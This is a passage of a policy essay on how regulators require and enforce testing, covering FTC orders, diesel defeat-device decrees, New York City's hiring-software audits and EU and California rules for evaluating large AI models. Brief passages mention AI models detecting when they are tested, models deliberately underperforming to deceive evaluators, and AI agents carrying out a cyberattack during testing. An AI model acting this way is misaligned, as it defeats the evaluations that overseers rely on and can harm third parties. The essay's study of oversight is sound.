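The last duty resembles a proposal by Lauren Willis of Loyola Law School, in *Performance-Based Remedies* (2017), for dealing with companies that deceive their customers. A court usually orders such a company to stop using certain words or to add a disclosure, but the company can obey and still mislead just as many people with its new wording. Willis would instead have the court require the company to show, through independent testing of its customers, that few of them were still confused. The company could choose how to reduce the confusion, because it already knows its customers and experiments with its marketing, and so can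 find out what works better than a judge can.

For face recognition in a shop, an outside tester could send in volunteers who are not on the watchlist and count how many set off an alert. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 visits with no false alerts. Staff must not know who the volunteers are. The test would be expensive, but it would check the real cameras, watchlist and threshold together and leave the experts less to dispute. If the tester also recorded how often staff confronted a volunteer, the test would come close to measuring the injury that the FTC alleged in its case against Rite Aid.

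The approach works badly for rare harms. Detroit police ran only nine face searches in 2025, so a year without a wrongful arrest would be weak evidence that their procedures were safe. In such cases, an order has to regulate the steps that lead to the harm, as Detroit's does.

The choice of which result to measure also matters. Meta's housing-ad settlement came close to Willis's idea, but its targets did not account for how many people saw each ad, so Meta could meet them while its ads reached fewer people.

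### What Facebook's assessor looked at

In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC consent order that required a privacy program and an outside assessment every two years. Facebook hired and paid PricewaterhouseCoopers to do the assessments. In 2017, the firm reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively for the previous two years.

During those two years, Facebook learned from a newspaper that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The quiz had collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom were only Facebook friends of people who took it. The assessments did not reveal the transfer, and the FTC opened an investigation only after press reports in March 2018.

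In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found that the Facebook and Google assessments were often "attestations," in which managers make claims about their company's controls and the assessor gives an opinion on whether those claims are fair. Suppose managers claim that Facebook makes every app developer accept its privacy rules. An assessor can confirm this and report that the control works, even if nobody checks what developers do with the data.

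The companies in effect set the standard they had to meet, according to Gizmodo's report on the study. In the same report, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, said FTC staff should not call an assessment an audit. The privacy association IAPP reported that Gray urged the FTC to reject such vague reports, which let companies choose what to cover.

The assessor's incentives made this worse. Assessments are lucrative for accounting and security firms, and a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason not to embarrass its client. Even so, PricewaterhouseCoopers could have worked honestly and carefully on the questions it was given and still missed Cambridge Analytica.

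Since the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, the company's assessor has had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certificate.

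Under the new arrangement, the assessor found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program, which the FTC cited in May 2023 when it proposed tightening the order. This is only one case, but it suggests an assessor can be useful even when the company pays. Control over reappointment and access to evidence seem to matter more than who pays. Guidehouse saw only totals when it checked Meta's housing ads. For Meta's age checks, the states helped choose the auditor and secured access to raw data.

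### What a second violation costs

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so an order's main threat is the penalty for breaking it. Facebook, Twitter and Rite Aid were all under FTC orders when the agency accused them of new violations.

| | Earlier order | Main allegation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | 2012, on privacy | Misled users about their control over their data | $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue |
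| Twitter, 2022 | 2011, on privacy and security | Used security contact details to target ads | $150 million, about 3% of the previous year's revenue |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | 2010, on data security | Failed to oversee its vendors' security | None |

Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use that information. This continued for six years under the order, until Twitter disclosed it in 2019, and affected more than 140 million people. The penalty was about $1 per affected person. Rite Aid paid nothing, probably because it was bankrupt when it settled.

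Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement despite its penalty, partly because it did not change the company's business model.

The maximum civil penalty is currently $53,088 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how violations are counted. The FTC would need about 94,000 violations to reach $5 billion, which is easy if each affected user counts separately. If the agency could count only days, seven years of continuously violating a single duty would bring a penalty of at most about $136 million.

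A testing duty is likely to fall on the cheaper side of this line. A company that skipped its annual test and ignored the duty for a full year would risk about $19.4 million if each day counted as a violation. That could ruin a small vendor, but Meta takes in roughly that much in an hour. Orders could increase the possible penalty by prohibiting each use of an untested system, since the FTC could then argue that every customer scanned was a separate violation.

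### When the regulator changes its mind

These penalties don't matter if the agency no longer wants the order. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, which had barred the company from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans and the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, made the decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Ferguson had voted against the case in 2024.

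The commissioners concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order did not benefit consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner." Under its previous leadership, the agency had relied on more than potential misuse, alleging that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews that might contain false information.

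Rytr's order was a ban rather than a testing duty, but its cancellation matters for testing because of the policy behind it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr decision was the first to carry out that instruction, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, expects the agency to demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). A duty to test before deployment applies before the product has hurt anyone, so it is harder to justify under that approach unless the company has already caused harm, as Rite Aid allegedly had.

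### The July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. It reasoned that consumers expect AI systems to aim for the truth, so a company may be deceiving them if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. The proposal applies even if the company is trying to obey a state law, and the FTC gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the passage. A company might avoid the charge by telling users that its model puts other aims ahead of those they would expect.

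According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the proposal carries out an executive order directing the FTC to explain how section 5 would override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." The FTC described such laws as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation.

The law firm Spencer Fane says an AI system's ordinary mistakes would not count as deception, but overstating its accuracy still could. Orders like those against IntelliVision and Workado, which cover accuracy claims, therefore fit the new policy.

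The critics raise separate objections about states' powers and free speech. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a consumer protection law can't be deceptive and that only Congress can override state AI laws, which it has repeatedly declined to do. EFF (2026) called on the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF also says that vague terms would help officials pressure developers informally.

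Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, add that developers correct for bias because biased data make systems inaccurate in the first place. Free Press, an advocacy group, would rather the FTC promote transparency and regular audits.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. EPIC is right that the policy could not repeal Colorado's law, and the law firm BCLP notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. But a company could still be caught between a state that wants it to correct for bias and a federal agency that might call an undisclosed correction deceptive.

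### The end of disparate-impact claims

On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact cases, which don't require proof that a company meant to discriminate. It also gave up all discrimination claims under section 5, but it will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* begins with a legal argument against bringing these claims under Section 5, which never mentions discrimination, lists no protected groups, and doesn't explain when a company may justify a difference. In 2023, a federal court in Texas rejected a similar reading of another agency's power over unfair practices. The current commissioners also accuse their predecessors of avoiding judges. In August 2024, the FTC included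 an unfair-discrimination claim in a settlement with the car dealer Coulter, then left it out of a nearly identical complaint the next day against a dealer that had refused to settle.

The FTC's other argument, about fairness, is that a company can reliably protect itself from disparate-impact claims only by balancing its results by race, which would itself be discriminatory. The agency also criticizes the evidence in such cases, particularly a method that infers people's race from their surnames and addresses. Meta's housing-ad targets relied on such estimates.

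Critics reply that most discrimination by software is unintentional. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* cites a health-care algorithm that, without anyone having to intend it, gave Black patients less funding because they had tended to seek less care early in an illness. The group also argues that the credit law does allow disparate-impact claims, and the FTC concedes that some district courts have agreed. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that the doctrine remains in Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, and that no agency can repeal it.

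The FTC has the stronger argument when it says section 5 is not a discrimination law, but that doesn't make bias testing illegitimate. Staff who wrongly accuse a shopper of theft injure her whatever her race. If a store's software misidentifies Black women far more often than other customers, measuring errors by group shows the store who is being hurt. The store can then buy better software without treating any customer differently because of race.

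The current commissioners may not accept that distinction. Alongside the August statement, the FTC reviewed past decisions that relied on statistical analyses and agreed to modify compliance duties for two car dealers and a person formerly associated with Coulter. The statement doesn't mention Rite Aid or formally cancel any order's testing requirements. Still, new FTC orders are unlikely to require a search for bias, as Rite Aid's did, and a company already under such a duty has good reason to ask for its removal. A duty to support a claim such as "zero gender or racial bias" is safer from such changes, because the violation is the false claim.

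The policy could change again under another president. In March 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, including Alvaro Bedoya, who had warned that companies misusing biometric systems might have to accept an independent assessor. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may remove FTC commissioners over policy differences, according to American Banker. A 20-year order spans five presidential terms, and each new president can now replace the commissioners who enforce it.

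### Judges and states as a backup

A court-entered decree is harder to cancel than an FTC order. The Commission itself reopened and ended the Rytr order, while changing Rite Aid's 2023 order would have required a judge's approval. If one party objects to changing a decree, the other generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. If both sides want the change, as new FTC leadership and a regulated company might, they are more likely to get it, but they still have to justify it publicly to an independent judge.

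However, the court can't make the regulator look for violations, and judges usually act only when someone brings them a problem. Meta's housing-ad settlement was a court judgment that ran until June 2026, yet the Justice Department's published compliance reports stop at August 2024. If the department had stopped checking, the judge might never have known whether Meta was still meeting its targets.

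Adding enforcers makes an order less dependent on any one agency. If six attorneys general could each act alone, and each independently had a 20% chance of pursuing a given violation, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The real chance would probably be lower, because attorneys general talk to one another and each may leave the work to someone else. Political variety also helps, so the bipartisan committee of six that oversees Meta's age-check judgment is a useful precaution against a change of party in any one state.

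States can also work with a federal agency. According to JD Supra, Arizona joined the FTC in suing Coulter and accused the dealer of charging Latino customers more. The FTC's new reading of section 5 doesn't change what Arizona may do under its own laws, and the agency said in August that its statement does not preempt state law. But joint enforcement protects a testing duty only if the state has its own right to enforce it and receives the test results directly.

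Detroit's settlement gives the right to enforce it to the person who was harmed, Robert Williams, though only until 2028.

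## What happens when a testing duty is extended from one company to a whole industry?

Extra enforcers can keep an order in force, but it still binds only the company that agreed to it. To reach that company's competitors, a government needs a general rule. In 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a rule that applied tests from consent decrees with makers of heavy diesel engines to the whole industry. New York City required bias audits of hiring software from 2023, with no earlier order to copy. Researchers who checked 391 employers that year found published audits from only 18.

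### Engines that passed in the laboratory

On October 22, 1998, seven companies that made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States settled with the federal government, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The government alleged that 1.3 million engines contained "defeat devices," software that cut back the pollution controls during highway driving. On the highway, the engines emitted up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

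The official test ran an engine for 20 minutes in a laboratory. It simulated stop-and-go city driving, while the engines used a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. An engine's computer can save fuel by injecting it earlier, but combustion then gets hotter and produces more nitrogen oxides. The test hardly covered steady highway driving, so software that changed modes there did not need to recognize a laboratory.

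A test that includes some highway driving can still miss excess emissions if it averages the results. The limit for 1998 engines was 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of work. An engine that emitted 12 grams per brake horsepower-hour for a fifth of its work and 2 grams for the rest would average exactly 4 and meet the limit.

In 1997, about nine years after the first affected engines went on sale, EPA discovered the problem by testing one company's engine. The government estimated that the engines emitted 1.3 million extra tons of nitrogen oxides in 1998, or 6% of all such emissions from vehicles and industry. The government also said, in its 1998 Federal Register notice of the decree with Mack and Renault, that the companies had not adequately disclosed the software to EPA. The makers continued to deny breaking the law, according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines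 Engine Makers*, and no trial settled the question.

The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, then the largest in environmental enforcement history but only about $64 per engine. EPA also expected them to spend over $850 million on cleaner new engines, repairs to old ones and more testing.

### Tests that cover ordinary driving

The decrees kept the old laboratory test and added others that were harder to pass with software of this kind. Most of the companies agreed that their engines would meet the new tests by October 1, 2002. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* describes how the tests work and explains why the state later adopted them.

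| Test | What the engine does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original federal test | Follows a 20-minute stop-and-go cycle | The standard, on average |
| Steady-state test | Idles, then holds 12 fixed combinations of speed and load | The standard, as a weighted average |
| Maximum allowable emissions | Holds other steady combinations of speed and load | A cap calculated from the results at the nearest fixed combinations |
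| Not-to-exceed test | Runs anywhere within a broad zone of speeds and loads, in the laboratory or on the road | 1.25 times the standard |

On its own, the steady-state test would be easy to cheat, because a maker could program an engine to run cleanly only at the published settings. The caps in the third row prevent this. In EPA's version of the test, the agency can pick three extra settings, which it calls "mystery points," without telling the maker in advance. The not-to-exceed test also covers changes of speed and load, and it can measure emissions over as little as 30 seconds of driving, so low emissions elsewhere can't offset high emissions on a stretch of highway.

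Six of the seven companies also had to meet a stricter standard of 2.5 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined by October 2002, while other makers had until the 2004 model year. The not-to-exceed limit for a 2.5-gram engine is about 3.1 grams, but the parties didn't demand that limit at once. Mack told EPA that its decree at first allowed 7 grams, 3 above the 4-gram standard, which was loose but well below three times the limit. Negotiators could set an interim figure that suited the engines a company was already making.

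The companies also had to answer to a judge. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked for more time to meet the 2002 deadline, but the federal court in Washington refused on September 5, less than four weeks before the deadline, according to EPA. The decrees still needed enforcement after that. EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* lists later agreements with Cummins over a dispute and over alleged failures to comply.

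### From seven companies to every maker

EPA published its general rule on October 6, 2000, rather than rely on suing makers one at a time. In *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution from 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000), the agency wrote that it did not consider enforcement the best long-term way to keep engines clean on the road. The rule applied the steady-state and not-to-exceed tests to all makers of heavy diesel engines. DieselNet's *US EPA signs final 2004 HD engine emission rule* points out that the rule also made the tests more permanent, because parts of the decrees would expire.

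EPA did not copy all of the decrees' testing terms into its general rule. The decrees had set provisional limits for a "load response" test, which the parties were to revise once they had data, but the general rule only required manufacturers to submit their results from that test.

General Motors and Isuzu, which were outside the decrees, complained to California that the new tests came from private negotiations they had no part in, and that the tests did not reflect the engines they made. The Engine Manufacturers Association, a trade group, told EPA that negotiators had based the not-to-exceed limits on 1998 engines, while the rule would apply to engines with different technology. It also objected that EPA had relied on confidential data from individual makers, which the public could not examine.

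The complaint about confidentiality is partly justified. In its July 2000 replies to comments, EPA reported that several makers could already meet the limit across more than 90% of the zone, but outsiders could see only a summary of the data. The agency also cited published engineering studies and described how better turbochargers and fuel injection could bring the rest of the zone within the limit. It could not yet cite results from the decrees, because the companies had two more years to comply. EPA said their agreement to the 2002 deadline gave it "additional confidence" but was not the basis for its finding that the standard was appropriate.

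General Motors and Isuzu also argued that total emissions matter to the environment, so capping emissions at each moment of driving would add cost for little benefit. That would be a good argument if average emissions in the laboratory matched those on the road, but the defeat devices had shown that the two could differ greatly.

The not-to-exceed limit also made violations simpler for regulators to prove. The existing ban on defeat devices covered software that made pollution controls less effective in "normal vehicle operation and use," with exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage, so a maker could dispute whether the ban covered its software. Under the new limit, EPA had to show that emissions exceeded a number, which avoids much of the dispute between experts that doomed the LabMD order.

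### A two-year gap

EPA had proposed to start the tests with 2004 engines but delayed them until the 2007 model year. The Clean Air Act gives makers of heavy engines four years' notice of a new standard and three years before it can change again. The decrees required the tests for only two years from October 2002, so even the companies accused of cheating would not have been subject to them in the 2005 and 2006 model years.

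California closed the gap for engines sold there by requiring the tests starting in 2005. It estimated that this would prevent more than 17 tons of excess nitrogen oxide emissions a day in 2006 and add at most $824 to the roughly $108,000 price of a heavy truck. Engine makers objected that the federal waiting periods also bound the state. The state answered that it was changing the tests, not the standards. The Engine Manufacturers Association noted that officials had deleted the words "Standards and" from the proposal's title after it raised this objection with them.

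The association was right that a broader test can force a company to redesign its engines even if the emissions limit stays the same. But the state had a fair answer to the claim that this was a new burden, because the old standard rested on the assumption that engines would be about as clean on the road as in the laboratory, and the broader tests enforced it.

### What happened on the road

The decrees required companies to invest in ways to measure emissions from moving trucks. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) then required all makers of heavy diesel engines to take such measurements with portable equipment, starting with 2007 vehicles, and to report the results regularly. The limit on nitrogen oxides for new engines fell to 0.20 grams in 2007, a twentieth of the 1998 figure, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emission standards and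 supplemental requirements for 2007 and later model year*. Those provisions were still in the code in August 2026.

The amount of pollution the decrees prevented is harder to establish. On the day of the settlement, the Justice Department predicted that they would prevent 75 million tons over 27 years and reduce nitrogen oxides from diesel engines by a third as of 2003. Measurements from trucks in use would be much better evidence than these forecasts.

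Volkswagen later cheated in a similar way with its diesel cars, but its software did detect the laboratory test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel (some AI models can also detect when they are being tested). Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, which measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the US limit. EPA publicly accused the company in 2015.

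The 2005 rule on road testing covered heavy vehicles, so it did not apply to Volkswagen's cars. The decrees and rules also did not ensure lasting compliance by the companies that had signed. In 2024, Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over new claims that some of its engines had defeat devices, according to Local News Matters' *AG Bonta announces largest ever clean air settlement with diesel engine manufacturer* (2024). That is about 20 times the total penalties all seven companies paid in 1998, without adjusting for inflation.

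### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Since July 5, 2023, employers have been allowed to use such software only if it has had an independent audit within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes:

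Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though doing so might break others.

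For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers in the fall of 2023 and spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit results and notices to candidates. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

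The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, only one may have to audit it. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that a company can avoid being covered by the law by having human managers play the main part in its decisions.

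Each employer judges for itself whether it meets that description, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gives a score. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such software, may have decided the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied when they made contact, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, which suggests the law changed at least some behavior.

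### What the published audits left out

The audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer can save money by keeping a bad result private. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination suit for a larger sum. Promising not to use published audits against employers would encourage more of them to publish, but it would also protect companies whose tools discriminate.

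*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits found by November 2024, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and some smaller employers and vendors. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a report often contains dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted.

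Many of the ratios were unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people apply to the employer in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 are women and the software rejects them, the selection rate for women falls to 40 out of 150 and the ratio falls to 0.53. If the software selects them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

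The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and some audits used randomly generated scores instead of data from real applicants. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the hiring software does.

### One problem found out of seventeen

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which waited for complaints. Job seekers were unlikely to complain because they could rarely tell whether an employer was using a tool the law covered. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

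In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company might have broken the law.

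The low number of violations was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Its new leadership has also named discrimination by AI among its concerns, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

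### What a general rule has to supply for itself

A consent decree names the company it binds, but a general rule has to define who is covered, and the definition works best if an outsider can check it. A heavy diesel engine can't legally go on sale in the United States without an EPA certificate, so no maker can avoid the tests by failing to report that the rule applies. Coverage under New York City's hiring-software law depends on how an employer uses the software internally, which is harder for an outsider to check. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of those filed.

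A decree also follows a particular failure, which helps show what to test. EPA knew that engines polluted more in steady highway driving, so it tested them under those conditions. New York had no such case to work from when it wrote Local Law 144, which requires audits only for race and sex bias. Such an audit would have missed the problem in the first federal settlement over bias in hiring software, in 2023, which involved a program that automatically rejected older applicants. Legislators who start without a documented failure can easily choose the wrong measure, as Virginia's did when they left false matches out of their accuracy rule for police face recognition.

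Both industries lobbied over the rules. Engine makers won a later start, but EPA kept the 1.25 limit. It could answer claims that the tests were impossible by pointing out that most of the companies in the decrees had already agreed to pass similar ones. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that lobbying shaped New York's definition of a covered tool and its decision to leave out age and disability. Because a delay eventually ends, it can do less damage than a narrower definition.

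A general rule is still worthwhile because a decree binds only the companies that signed it. California noted that engines from other makers had the same kind of electronic controls, so those companies could have written similar software. They would also have had a commercial advantage. The state estimated that a competitor exempt from the new tests could have saved up to $824 per heavy truck, and its engines could have used less fuel on the highway. The general rule removed that advantage, yet Mack, Detroit Diesel and Navistar, which had all signed decrees, objected to its terms.

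## What evaluation do the rules for general-purpose models now require?

New York City's hiring law let each employer decide whether it was covered. The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are harder to avoid because they apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York State's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause a catastrophe, but none sets a pass mark, so each developer decides in writing how much danger is too much.

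The EU's rules are the strictest, because since August 2026 its regulator has been able to test a model itself and fine the developer. No US federal statute appears to require any evaluation. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during testing. A judge could eventually order the company to change how it tests.

### Which models the rules cover

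The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ and apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A common estimate of the training computation is:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both.

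Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. New York City does not require such a notice for hiring software.

The threshold measures how much computation went into training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A smaller model trained with better methods can match an older, larger one and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, but California's attorney general has no similar power.

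### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

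The article doesn't explicitly require evaluation before release. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market," but recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create duties. A developer that released a model first and tested it later might therefore argue that it had complied. That argument would be weak, because the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development or its placing on the market, and a company can hardly reduce the risks of a release after the fact. The word "development" also extends the duty to models that a company is still training or using only internally.

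The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, sets out the details. A developer can follow the Code to show that it meets its obligations under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the Commission another way.

Under the Code, a developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The developer defines tiers for each risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and states which tiers it considers acceptable. It then tests the model and compares the results with the tiers. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

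The Code requires testers to try hard to draw out a model's full abilities, since a weak result may only reflect poor tools or too little time. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them by deliberately underperforming.

However, the developer chooses the tiers. Suppose one company holds back any model that succeeds in more than 50% of its attempts to break into a simulated corporate network, while another sets the limit at 10%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would pass at the first company and fail at the second, even though both followed the Code's procedure. The regulator can challenge the higher limit, because each company has to justify its choice, but there is no official limit to compare it with.

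The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few organizations can do this work, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface, or access to its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a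 risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with revenue below €500 million. A company with €50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a startup with €20 million could in theory lose three-quarters of a year's revenue.

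The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access. Unlike the FTC under the Rite Aid order, the AI Office can run a test that the developer did not choose, much as the EPA could with diesel engines. But the AI Office has no duty to test any model. It is supposed to act when the paperwork is inadequate or when it suspects a danger, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

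By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is weak evidence about how strict the Office will be. If the Commission fines a developer for poor testing, the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision. The two sides might then argue about what counted as "state of the art," the kind of dispute the US government lost in the Bayer case.

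The AI Office receives a full report on each model, normally by the time of its release, but signatories to the Code have to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains later changes to the Act. The Commission proposed them mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. It did not propose weakening the evaluation duty in Article 55.

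### California enforces the developer's own plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they will do about the risk, and how they use outside evaluators. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

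California requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played when it releases a new model. The developer can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The public therefore gets more information under California's rules than under the EU's, although the EU's regulator gets more than California's.

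SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and forbids false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so, but it does not prescribe any particular test. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability and to hold back any that exceeds a stated score. If the company skips the test, the state can prove a violation by comparing the promise with the record. A rival that promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations" can consider them, decide against them and release the model without breaking its promise.

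Under SB 53, a large AI developer is judged against its own statements, as IntelliVision and Workado are under their orders. But it can't escape the duty by staying silent, because the law lists the subjects that the developer's framework has to address. The developer can still be vague about those subjects, and it can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

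Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than the penalty, particularly if its customers or investors care about its reputation for safety.

SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. Large developers must, by default every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain test results.

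### New York's version

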